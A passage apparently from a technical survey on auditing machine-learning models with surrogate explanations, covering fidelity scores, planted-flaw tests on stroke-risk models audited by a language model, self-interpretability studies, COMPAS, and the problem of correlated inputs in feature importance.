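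The large coefficients are hard to find because 100 words have about 75 million sets of five. Kang and colleagues arrange the deletions in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a noisy message. Each strong interaction produces a recognisable signature in the outputs, which a decoder uses to identify the words involved. The method works only if a few interactions dominate.

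Each surrogate's score comes from applying the formula for summary $R^2$ to 10,000 new random deletions of each text. The texts were film reviews, paragraphs with questions that require counting or arithmetic, and sets of articles with questions that require combining facts. LIME provides the linear surrogate for comparison.

| Text | Linear $R^2$ | SPEX $R^2$ | Average number of SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|
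| Reviews, 32–63 words | 67% | 93% | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | 71% | 82 |
| Paragraphs, 32–63 words | 29% | 58% | 77 |
| Paragraphs, 512–1,023 words | 46% | 55% | 36 |
| Articles, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 87% | 108 |
| Articles, 64–127 sentences | 53% | 63% | 73 |

Interactions clearly matter, especially for the short sets of articles, where the linear surrogate missed most of the variance. But reaching 93% for a short review took 150 terms, more than twice as many as the review has words, so the surrogate is sparse only compared with the huge number of possible terms. Explaining a single text also took between about 16,000 and 43,000 queries.

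Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of queries about tenfold for equally faithful explanations. They noticed that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of those words usually do too. Boosted trees learn this pattern well, so the method first fits them to the model's outputs on randomly damaged texts. It then converts the trees exactly into a sum of the terms above and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the full set. With more queries, these surrogates kept improving after linear ones had levelled off.

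The essay study used the forest as its final surrogate and described it with SHAP values. Butler and colleagues go further by converting the trees into an explicit formula and scoring that formula against the language model itself. The formula is still long, but its $R^2$ measures the fit of the explanation that the reader sees.

Like forward search, boosted trees can miss an interaction among several inputs when no smaller effects lead to it. They did poorly in a simulation with ten such interactions, each among five inputs. An auditor would notice the failure from a low score on new deletions, but wouldn't learn which words interact.

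### Observed texts or damaged ones?

Real essays keep their natural correlations. Longer essays tend to have richer vocabulary and better grammar, and a surrogate fitted to them can't easily tell which of these the scorer rewards. Deletion breaks such links because a separate coin flip decides the fate of each part. Without a penalty, the linear weight of part $i$ in a large sample is

$$w_i = \mathrm{E}[f \mid v_i = 1] - \mathrm{E}[f \mid v_i = 0],$$

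the average effect of putting that part back. If the difference is clearly not zero, the model relies on that part of the text. A weight in the essay regressions doesn't have this meaning, however high the surrogate's score.

The drawback of deleting sentences is that the model has to read strange texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Because the deletion changes the meaning of another sentence, the surrogate's weight for the deleted sentence may reflect an effect that has little to do with where Charlie lives. Single words depend on each other even more, and the rank correlations were lower when the researchers deleted words instead of sentences.

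Random deletion also concentrates the audit sample far from the original text. A text with 100 parts loses about 50 on average, and only about one sample in 25,000 keeps 70 or more. A high score therefore reflects how the model handles texts with about half their parts missing. With two duplicate sentences, the surrogate predicts that deleting one from the full text will lower the output by 0.5, but the actual effect is zero. An auditor who cares about small changes should include some light deletions in the sample and score them separately.

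The two designs also differ in scope. A regression on thousands of essays can support a general claim, such as "longer essays get higher scores." Deletions explain one text at a time, and the fourth sentence of one essay has no counterpart in the next.

Editing real texts can combine some of the advantages of both. To investigate the puzzle about the Conventions scorers, an auditor could correct the grammar in a few hundred essays without changing the ideas or the number of sentences, then compare the scores before and after. The corrected essays would still read like essays. If the scores rose, the scorers would be responding to grammar that the 61 features did not measure. If the scores hardly changed, the scorers would more likely be rewarding generally good writing.

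## Tests on models whose reliance is known

Testing whether the audit works requires a model whose use of its inputs is already known. A hospital's stroke model or an essay scorer won't do, because nobody knows in advance which inputs it relies on. Summary $R^2$ can't replace this test, because two surrogates can reproduce the same outputs from different inputs.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, raise this objection to fidelity scores in general. They also note that "ground truth" can mean either the process that produced the data or the inputs that move the model's predictions, including any that the model uses by mistake. An audit describes the model, so only the second kind of ground truth can show whether the audit is right. The simulations that tested RATE and the search for missing interactions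 instead used the formula behind the data, which the full model may not have learned.

Researchers have found several ways to know what a model uses:

- Write the model by hand.
- Add a known function to the output of a trained model.
- Plant a pattern in the training data, then measure how much of it the trained model picked up.
- Take the developer's word for which inputs the model receives.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure importance directly, by removing one component of an input at a time and recording how far the output falls. They use artificial data in which a removal doesn't create an unrealistic case. This method can still miss reliance. Suppose a model gives a high risk to anyone with at least one of two warning signs. For a patient with both, removing either sign changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. To detect the reliance, the researcher would also have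 to try patients with only one sign.

### Errors planted in stroke models

Liu and Yang added known functions to models trained on real patients. For each of the two outcomes, they trained four kinds of model on the 11,749 stroke patients who enrolled up to March 1995: a logistic regression with curves for some inputs, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input and a few pairwise interactions. Each of these eight clean models gave a patient with the bad outcome a higher risk than a patient without it about 79% of the time.

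Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each clean model $f$ by adding a function $\delta$ to its log-odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

Each copy has a different kind of flaw:

- In an under-predicted subgroup, $\delta$ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with hemianopia (the loss of half the visual field). The subgroups held 6% to 13% of the training patients.
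- For a reversed risk factor, $\delta(x) = -2\,(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor absent, or with age set to the median. In one logistic regression, drowsiness added about 1.1 to the log-odds before the change and subtracted about 1.1 after it.
- An implausible step adds or subtracts 1 above some cutoff in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. One model gave everyone over 69 an extra 1.

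Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a 50% risk into 27%, so these are serious errors for the patients they affect.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws, or that anyone had planted any. Its only tool ran short programs that queried the model. A typical audit took 16 minutes and used 12 programs. The auditor had to return a surrogate and a list of problems, in a format that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first audit and kept every program the auditor ran. In the query-only audits, the auditor never used these programs to try to look inside the tool.

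For comparison, they fitted a 42-term "analyst's surrogate" to each model's log-odds by least squares. Most of its terms were single inputs or curves. The auditor's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about a fifth of them products of two inputs. Averaged over all 32 models, summary $R^2$ was 0.976 for the auditor's surrogates and 0.959 for the analyst's, and their typical gaps from the models' log-odds were about 0.13 and 0.19.

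| Kind of model | Auditor's $R^2$ | Analyst's $R^2$ | Flaws found in all three audits | Problems listed per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval for the success rate of 80% to 99%. The auditor missed the smallest reversal, in which a visuospatial disorder lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it by about 0.29.

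Access to the weights made almost no difference. The auditor's surrogates for the two clean neural networks averaged 0.951 when the auditor could read the weights and 0.947 when it could only send queries.

### Why the score didn't reveal the flaws

The analyst's surrogates had an average fidelity score of 0.959 on a set of models in which three out of four contained a serious error. A surrogate that copies an error isn't penalized for it, because the score measures fidelity, not accuracy. A linear surrogate would give drowsiness a negative weight, and only a reader who knows that drowsiness is a bad sign after a stroke would notice that the weight shouldn't be negative.

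A surrogate that omits the flaw may still match the model's predictions closely. Suppose a flawed model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.3, and the flaw subtracts 1 from the log-odds of 8% of patients. The flaw then accounts for at most $0.08 \times 0.92 / 1.3^2$, or 4.4%, of the variance. A surrogate that reproduces everything else could miss the subgroup completely and still explain over 95% of the variance.

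The table supports the same conclusion. The neural networks had the lowest scores, yet the auditor found all six of their flaws every time. The only miss was in a logistic regression, the kind of model that both surrogates reproduced best.

What did find the flaws was looking for them. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script that can only query the model, and it found all 24. The script looks for each kind of flaw separately:

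1. For subgroups, it fits the model's log-odds with one weight per input, then adds a term for membership of a candidate subgroup and reads off that term's weight.
2. For reversals, it goes through a list of established risk factors and flags any that lower the predicted risk on average.
3. For steps, it moves one input across its range, averages the predictions over patients at each value, and looks for a jump.

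The subgroup search is a projection with one extra term, so the regression can measure an omitted subgroup once the auditor thinks to add a term for it.

The script had an unfair advantage, because its authors knew which three kinds of flaw they had planted and gave it the list of risk factors. The language model had to supply its own medical knowledge and design its own search. But its instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the 96% is weak evidence of how well it would find other kinds.

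The study also doesn't test a sparse audit, because nobody asked for the five most important inputs. Planting a flaw changes how a model uses its inputs more than which ones it uses. The result supports querying a model for specific faults, but it doesn't show how often a short surrogate would have kept the right inputs.

### Too many problems

The auditor also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. It listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the model. For example, a reported step passed if the average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 at the stated cutoff. Of the checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

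Most of the failed reports had some basis in the model. Liu and Yang sorted the failures after seeing the results and found that 412 described something present in the model but smaller than 0.25. Nearly all of these were small steps in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, whose predictions consist of steps. Another 79 held for at least 5% of patients, though not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, did not show up in the model at all, although some may hold for the particular patient the auditor had constructed.

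In the flawed models, 68 of the 69 audits that found the planted flaw listed it first. This ranking is less useful in practice, because an auditor doesn't know whether the model has a serious flaw. On the clean models, 21 of 24 audits still listed at least one problem. The top item passed the check in only six of those 21 audits, and in 11 the problem it described did not exist. Someone who acted on the top item without checking it would often be trying to fix a sound model.

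This part of the test is also less certain than the rest, because Liu and Yang know exactly what they added to each model but not everything the clean models had already learned. Whether a small step counts as a false alarm depends on the chosen threshold.

### Patterns that a network may not learn

An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), instead planted patterns in the training data. It simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain, each described by ten clinical inputs and ten invented laboratory values. The invented values have no medical meaning, so a language model can't guess their effects from textbooks. In some datasets the risk of death rose once the third laboratory value passed 6, in others it rose only when two values were both high, and in the rest the laboratory values had no effect.

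Planting a pattern in data doesn't guarantee that a network learns it, so Liu and Yang queried each network before using it to confirm that it had learned at least half of the planted effect. They also checked that networks trained with nothing planted showed no such effect. They scored each surrogate against the strength of the effect in the network rather than in the formula used to plant it.

In one experiment, researchers lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65 by 3.0 on the log-odds scale, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home to die. The trained network's predictions for these women fell by only 1.6. An audit that reported 1.6 would be right about the network, but a test that used the data's 3.0 as the correct answer would count the audit as missing nearly half the effect.

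With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the planted effect in all 39 audits of networks that had one and raised no false alarms in 21 audits of networks that had none. The networks had between 353 and 38,401 weights. GPT-6 Astra also found the women farmers in all six attempts, while the best script placed the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. As before, reading the weights had no measurable benefit over queries.

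Summary $R^2$ did not indicate whether a network contained a planted effect. On networks with 3,457 weights, the surrogates scored 0.96 with the threshold planted, 0.92 with the interaction planted and 0.94 with nothing planted. A surrogate could also score poorly and still find a planted effect. When the auditor had to read the weights of small networks without running any calculations, three of its surrogates scored between 0.41 and 0.89, but all three estimated the threshold effect at about 90% of its true strength.

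The networks trained on data with the threshold also learned negative interactions between the third laboratory value and several others, which the simulation's formula doesn't contain. The same interactions appeared in three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients. An artefact of training can therefore recur every time a network is retrained, so agreement between retrained networks doesn't show that an effect is real.

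### Recovering the weights behind a language model's choices

Researchers can also train language models to weigh attributes in a chosen way, which allows another kind of test. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each shopper compares two options on five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per shopper without showing the models the weights.

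They then had each model make 50 new choices per shopper and fitted a logistic regression to the answers, much as in the study of language-model judges. Here each input is the difference between the two options on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Since the planted weights were random, common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the match.

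But an imperfect correlation could arise because the model didn't learn the planted weights exactly, or because the regression misestimated the weights it did learn, which can easily happen with only 50 yes-or-no answers. Plunkett and colleagues used the regression to confirm that the training had worked, so they had no separate measure of what the models had learned. Liu and Yang, by contrast, could measure the strength of the effect by querying each simulated network.

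A successor study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), repeated the exercise with Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights, and ran the regression at two points during training. The correlation was 0.82 at the early point and 0.92 at the later one. Because the recovery method was the same both times, at least part of the early shortfall probably came from the model and not from the regression.

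Their regression is also a projection in the strict sense, because they fitted it to the probability that the model gave each option instead of to the model's final choices. A choice that the model makes with 98% probability therefore counts for more than one it makes with 52%. With this extra information, 16 decisions per character were enough.

These are easy cases for a regression. The planted rule is a weighted sum, as is the surrogate. Atkinson and colleagues used only five attributes and drew their values at random, so no attribute could serve as a proxy for another. A correlation also doesn't measure overall scale, so it would be perfect even if every recovered weight were half its true size.

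Both studies also asked the models to state their own weights. At first the answers were much less accurate than the regression. The weights stated by the two GPT models had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with those recovered from their choices. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation was 0.25 at the early point, when the model was already choosing largely as trained, and 0.83 later. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that even accurate answers may come from a fact the model stored about itself during fine-tuning, rather than from access to how it decides. An auditor should treat such answers as hypotheses to test.

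Without planted weights, it is hard to tell whether the regression or the model's own account is wrong when the two disagree. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, regressions predicted 80% of several models' choices in new cases, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the regression's top attribute only 61% of the time. The closest thing to a known answer was a control in which the options differed on an attribute that should be irrelevant to a drug's merits, such as the symmetry of its packaging. The regression identified that attribute as the main driver in less than 2% of cases.

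### Scores with a known formula, and scores with missing inputs

Tan and colleagues ran the first checks of this kind on real risk scores, to validate their method before applying it to COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. They started with a published formula for judging whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops with the formula and fitted an additive surrogate with 40 inputs to the scores. Because the formula is also additive, the surrogate should have recovered its weights exactly. It did, giving the three inputs weights of 3, 1 and 1 and the others zero.

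A harder check used a Chicago police score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, but the police said the score used only eight. The surrogate received all 16 and gave importance only to those eight. Some of the others, which included race and sex, helped predict the actual shootings, so the surrogate reflected the score and not the outcome. This is close to what an audit of reliance needs to establish, although the check relies on the police's statement being accurate.

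A model's documentation can be wrong about how the model uses an input. The documentation for COMPAS describes its score as falling linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) by looking at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. That score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. They acknowledge that they can't verify their reconstruction, because only the company knows the formula.

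Unlike an auditor with query access, Tan and colleagues had only a table of people with their COMPAS scores, and the score might use inputs that were not in the table. Their test for missing inputs checks whether the errors of their two models, the mimic of the score and the predictor of the real outcome, are correlated. If COMPAS counts drug use, drug use predicts reoffending, and the table leaves it out, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people.

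For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, and for the other three audited scores it was close to zero. Other evidence is also consistent with inputs missing from the COMPAS data. On a scale from 1 to 10, a linear surrogate missed the COMPAS score by 2.1 points and a random forest by 2.0, so a more flexible form hardly helped. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the additive surrogate's error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Rudin and colleagues later listed inputs missing from the public data, including the COMPAS questionnaire's 12 items on work and education and ten on substance abuse.

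The test can't detect a missing input that has no bearing on the outcome, or one that the available inputs predict perfectly. It can also give a false positive, because if both models lack the same interaction, their errors can correlate even when no input is missing. When a score involves no randomness, a more direct test is to look for two people with identical entries in the table but different scores. If such a pair exists, the score must use something outside the table.

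Knowing that inputs are missing doesn't correct the surrogate. Tan and colleagues drew a curve for how COMPAS depends on age, but Rudin and colleagues object that it can't be read as COMPAS's actual dependence on age. If older people tend to answer the missing questions differently, age will act as a proxy for those answers in the surrogate, and the curve will combine their effect with that of age.

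## Correlated inputs and stand-ins

Take a model whose output is simply its first input, $f = x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$, but the model never reads it. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear surrogate that uses only $x_2$ is $0.95x_2$, and its average squared gap from the model is

$$\mathrm{E}(x_1 - 0.95x_2)^2 = 1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975.$$

Summary $R^2$ is therefore 90%. Anyone who took this surrogate as an account of what the model relies on would wrongly conclude that the model uses $x_2$, which has no effect on the output, and that it does not use $x_1$, which completely determines the output.

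Here $x_2$ is a *stand-in*, an input that correlates with one the model uses and can replace it in a surrogate. If both inputs are on the auditor's list, forward search selects $x_1$ first, because it scores 100%. But forward search can select a stand-in first when the model combines several inputs. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, with the two inputs now uncorrelated, and $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. The model does not use $x_3$, yet $x_3$ alone reproduces 98% of the variance, while $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone reproduces 50%. Forward search therefore selects $x_3$ first, and an auditor who stops at 95% reports only $x_3$. In a hospital, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be two symptoms and $x_3$ a nurse's overall rating of severity.

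Rudin (2018) warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate that behaves almost identically to a black box may use completely different features. A surrogate can therefore have a very high score and still omit an input the model uses.

### Harmless for prediction, serious for an audit

The swap is useful if the aim is to predict from inputs that are easier to collect. McLatchie and colleagues suggest looking for such swaps, because a hospital may be able to replace an invasive measurement with a less intrusive one that gives similar predictions. The surrogate $0.95x_2$ is typically off by 31% of a standard deviation of the model's predictions. A hospital that can accept this error has no reason to care which input the original model used, as long as the correlation holds.

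Correlated inputs can mislead an audit of a protected attribute. Suppose the law forbids lenders from using an applicant's age, which has a correlation of 0.95 with length of credit history. If a lender's model uses only age, a surrogate based on credit history scores 90% without including the forbidden input. A surrogate based on age also scores 90% on a model that uses only credit history. An auditor who trusted these scores could clear a lender who broke the law or accuse one who didn't.

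The dispute over COMPAS and race was about this gap. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a logistic regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score after accounting for criminal history, age and sex. Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression and also found a large weight for race, but they reject the conclusion because race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, and the regression assumed a linear effect of age, which is probably wrong.

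A surrogate that fits the wrong shape for age can give weight to race even when the score doesn't use it. Suppose a score depends only on age, giving 10 points to 20-year-olds and none to people aged 40 or 60, with equal numbers of people at each age. A racial group makes up 60% of the 20-year-olds and 30% of the people at each of the other ages. A surrogate with a straight line for age and a term for group membership gives members an extra 0.74 points, because membership partly corrects the error from fitting a straight line.

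Rudin and colleagues also fitted four kinds of surrogate, with and without race as an input, to the part of each COMPAS score that their age curve didn't explain. Leaving race out raised the typical error by only 1.6% to 3.1%. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. The comparison undermines ProPublica's inference, but it is weak evidence that COMPAS ignores race, because age and criminal history could stand in for race just as race could stand in for them. The published formula for the violence score has no term for race. Outsiders can't test the real system by changing one entry and seeing whether the score changes.

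### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who divide a prediction among its inputs have argued about the same gap for years. To give an input credit, they need to know what the model would predict without it, and there are two ways to fill in the missing value. One averages over the values that usually accompany the known inputs:

$$\mathrm{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The other draws the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, which breaks the correlation:

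$$\mathrm{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{-S}$ the inputs to fill in. For the model $f = x_1$, suppose only $x_2 = 2$ is known. If the inputs are normally distributed and correlated, averaging $f$ over values of $x_1$ drawn given $x_2 = 2$ gives 1.9, so $x_2$ appears to matter. Drawing $x_1$ independently of $x_2$ gives 0, the overall average, so $x_2$ gets no credit.

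Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that only independent draws are right. In their example, the model is $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is a perfect copy of $x_1$. Both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the rest. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Shapley values that keep the correlation give half of this difference to $x_2$, while those that break it give $x_2$ nothing.

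The "true to the model" position rests on a causal argument. A person's real characteristics may influence each other, but the numbers typed into a program are separate from those characteristics, and someone can change one number without changing another. The inputs cause the output, so an input's importance should reflect what happens to the output when someone changes that input.

Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it adds little. They trained linear models on data from smartphone motion sensors, using three randomly chosen measurements to predict a fourth, and repeated this 1,000 times. They defined the correct attribution for each input as its weight times its difference from its average. For a linear model, this is exactly the correlation-breaking Shapley value, so the benchmark presupposes that the correlation-breaking method is right.

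One argument for staying "true to the data" is that independent draws create impossible cases, for which the model's output may be meaningless. Another is that some researchers want to learn about the world, as in the gene experiment by Chen and colleagues. They note that such a researcher can instead train a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. In their experiment, this took seconds, while the calculation that preserves correlations took six hours. An auditor, however, has to work with the existing model.

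Chen and colleagues accept both versions but consider "true to the model" best for most uses of explanation methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions "a source of controversy" and compares them in a fairness test on four prediction tasks from US census data.

Projection onto real cases is "true to the data", even though it uses the model's predictions and no outcomes, because the average that sets a surrogate's ceiling is the formula that keeps the correlations between inputs. This makes projection poor evidence of which inputs the model relies on, but useful for detecting discrimination. A lender that removes sex from its model can still give women lower scores through their occupations or working hours. Changing the sex on an application would not change the score, since sex is no longer an input, but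 projecting the predictions onto sex would show the difference between men and women.

### Grouping inputs and listing alternatives

The simplest remedy is to report correlated inputs as a group. When they are examined one at a time, each misleadingly seems dispensable because another can replace it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, recommend removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together and then retraining the model, which they call the most reliable check they know of. An auditor with query access can change both inputs without retraining the model.

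However, a group result doesn't identify which input is responsible. "The model uses age or credit history" is true of either lender, but it doesn't show which of them broke the law.

To find the groups, McLatchie and colleagues compare their one-input surrogates and draw a *dendrogram*, a tree diagram that joins the most similar inputs first. The distance between inputs $j$ and $k$ is

$$d(j,k) = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(g_j, g_k)|,$$

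where $g_j$ and $g_k$ are the predictions of the two one-input surrogates. A distance of 0 means that the two surrogates rank and space the cases identically, apart from a possible reversal.

A dendrogram shows which inputs can stand in for each other, but not which one the model uses. If each surrogate is a straight line, its predictions are a rescaled copy of its input, so the distance between two inputs equals $1 - |\mathrm{corr}(x_j, x_k)|$. This formula doesn't depend on the model, so the dendrogram would be the same for a lender that used only age and one that used only credit history.

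Comparing inputs in pairs can also miss an input that stands in for a combination of others. The nurse's severity rating has a distance of 0.3 from each of the two symptoms, which looks like a moderate separation, but together the symptoms predict 98% of the variance in the rating. Regressing each input on all the others would reveal this.

Another remedy is to report several lists of inputs that score almost equally well, as Kowal does with the acceptable family. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) develops a related idea, model class reliance, which is the range of reliance on an input across all models of a given kind that perform nearly as well as the best one. Rudin and colleagues mention a separate analysis of this type that looked for the close approximations to COMPAS that depend most and least on race.

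The range can be too wide to help. For $f = x_1$ and a correlation of 0.95 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, linear surrogates in these two inputs that score at least 90% can give $x_2$ any weight from about −1 to 1. This range includes the model's own weight of zero on $x_2$, but also weights as large as the one it gives $x_1$. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) criticizes such ranges in general for showing only which values are possible, without estimating how important the input is. A wide range is still a useful warning that a single surrogate's weights can't be trusted as evidence of which inputs the model relies on.

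### Breaking the correlation

Of these remedies, only changing inputs independently tests reliance directly. To do this for a whole projection, an auditor can draw each input separately, fit the surrogate to the model's answers, and score it on cases drawn the same way. For $f = x_1$, a surrogate that uses only $x_2$ then scores 0% instead of 90%.

The drawback is that the model has to predict for cases unlike any in its training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status between records makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

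In one simulation, random forests were trained on 200 cases in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, while $x_2$ had no effect but a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forests' predictions followed $x_1$ closely. Almost no cases had one input high and the other low, so the trees filled those regions with averages from cases that shared a branch. Changing $x_2$ there changed the prediction, so shuffling its values made $x_2$ look important even though it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks trained on similar data were erratic in those regions, and their predictions varied much more from one trained network to another.

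This finding is correct for an audit of the trained forest. The forest's predictions do depend on $x_2$, which could matter if an unusual case arrived. But the auditor can't trust the size of the effect, since most of it may come from cases that never occur. Hooker and Mentch count the finding as misleading because they compare it with the formula behind the data.

The distortion can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston housing data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the average squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. When they allowed only realistic changes, the increase fell to 0.72, and access to highways and the property tax rate became the most important inputs. Shapley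 values were distorted too. To explain the prediction for a home worth $8,800, the software used altered records for which the regression predicted values as low as minus $1 million. A random forest was much less affected, as expected, because it averages outcomes from the training data and can't predict a value outside their range.

To make realistic changes, Borgonovo and colleagues use ranks to convert each input to a normal distribution. They predict the input from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors between cases, add them to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale. An input can then move only as far as it usually varies among similar cases. They prove that the altered cases follow the original distribution if the dependence between inputs is described by a Gaussian copula.

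But a test that makes only realistic changes can give a low or zero score to an input that the model uses. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a formula in which $x_1$ has a weight of 1 and $x_7$ a weight of 0.5. With independent inputs, the correct importance scores are 0.167 and 0.042. When $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with another input, its score falls to 0.033, below the 0.044 for $x_7$, although its weight is still twice as large. If another input is a perfect copy of $x_1$, no realistic change to $x_1$ alone is possible, so its score is zero.

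Independent changes avoid this error. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the corresponding index is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the input. An audit therefore needs independent changes to detect reliance and realistic ones to judge how much it matters. Retraining the model without an input, another common suggestion, tests whether a new model could perform well without the input, not whether the existing model relies on it or how much that reliance matters. An outside auditor also rarely has the training data.

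### Testing each input after a projection

An auditor who has finished a projection can check every input, kept or dropped, with direct changes:

1. Take a few hundred real records at random from the audit sample, and add some from any group that matters to the people relying on the audit.
2. For each input, make a free change in every record, to a value from anywhere in the input's range. Leave all the other inputs alone and record how far the output moves.
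3. Repeat with a realistic change, to a value taken from a record that is similar in other respects.
4. If identical queries can return different answers, measure that variation and ignore movements no larger than it.
5. If an input never moves the output, change its closest correlates to other values and test it again. This can catch a model that raises the risk when either of two warning signs is present.
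6. Report the share of records in which the output moved and the typical size of the movement, separately for free and realistic changes.

The results then correct the surrogate's list:

| Input | Output moves | Output doesn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The model relies on it, though its weight may include the effects of correlated inputs | It may be a stand-in, so look for a dropped input that correlates with it and moves the output |
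| Dropped | The model relies on it, but other inputs cover for it or its effect on the score is small | No reliance found in these records |

Changing the age on an application changes the output of one lender's model but not the other's. A few such queries therefore reveal which model depends on age, which the 90% score could not do.

With 25 inputs and 300 records, steps 2 and 3 take 15,000 queries, plus 300 for the original outputs. A program can do all of this, as one checked the reported problems in the study by Liu and Yang. If changing an input doesn't alter the output for any of 300 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95% confident that the same kind of change would alter the output for fewer than about 1% of similar records, but this doesn't prove that the model ignores the input.

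Some inputs are linked by definition, so changing one alone can describe an impossible person. The COMPAS formula uses a person's current age and their age at first arrest. Lowering only the current age of someone with no earlier arrests creates a person whose first arrest lies in the future. The stroke models have a similar problem because their inputs include both individual neurological deficits and the stroke syndrome that doctors identify from those deficits. Changing one input alone still tests whether the model uses it, but to estimate what would happen to a different but possible patient, the auditor has to change the linked inputs together.

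## What a high score leaves out: rare inputs, shifted data, accuracy and inner workings

Summary $R^2$ is an average over the audit sample, so a surrogate can score well and still be badly wrong about a few cases, or about cases unlike those in the sample. It also compares only the two models' outputs, so even when the score is high, the full model may predict badly or work quite differently from the surrogate.

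### A flag in one case in a thousand

Suppose a stroke model has a yes-or-no input for a clotting disorder that affects 1 patient in 1,000. The disorder raises the log-odds by three standard deviations of the model's other predictions. A surrogate reproduces the model perfectly, except that it omits this input. If the disorder is unrelated to the other inputs, the surrogate misses

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.999 \times 3^2}{1 + 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 3^2} \approx 0.9\%$$

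of the variance. It scores 99.1%, which Linero's rough guide would call essentially interchangeable with the full model. But if the standard deviation is 1.3, the model can give a patient with the disorder a 98% risk where the surrogate gives 50%. The planted subgroup flaws in the stroke models were easy to miss for the same reason, although those subgroups were much larger.

A surrogate can omit an input that never varies in the audit sample without lowering its score. If a disorder affects about one in 1,000 patients, there is a 14% chance that nobody in a sample of 2,000 has it. If everyone in the sample is male, the score can't show how the model treats pregnancy, however large the sample is.

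Whole regions can disappear into the average too. If a share $\mu_k$ of the sample lies in region $k$, and the mean squared gap between the two models there is $D_k$, the overall gap is

$$D = \sum_k \mu_k D_k.$$

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this for local surrogates. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points on a plane, chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. Close to the chosen locations, the mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities was 0.109. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the average over the whole neighbourhood, which was 0.054. On a scale much like summary $R^2$, the surrogates scored 0.26 near the locations they were meant to explain and 0.74 overall. All 50 locations were on the boundary between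 the classes, where the network is probably hard to approximate, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere.

### Finding what the average hides

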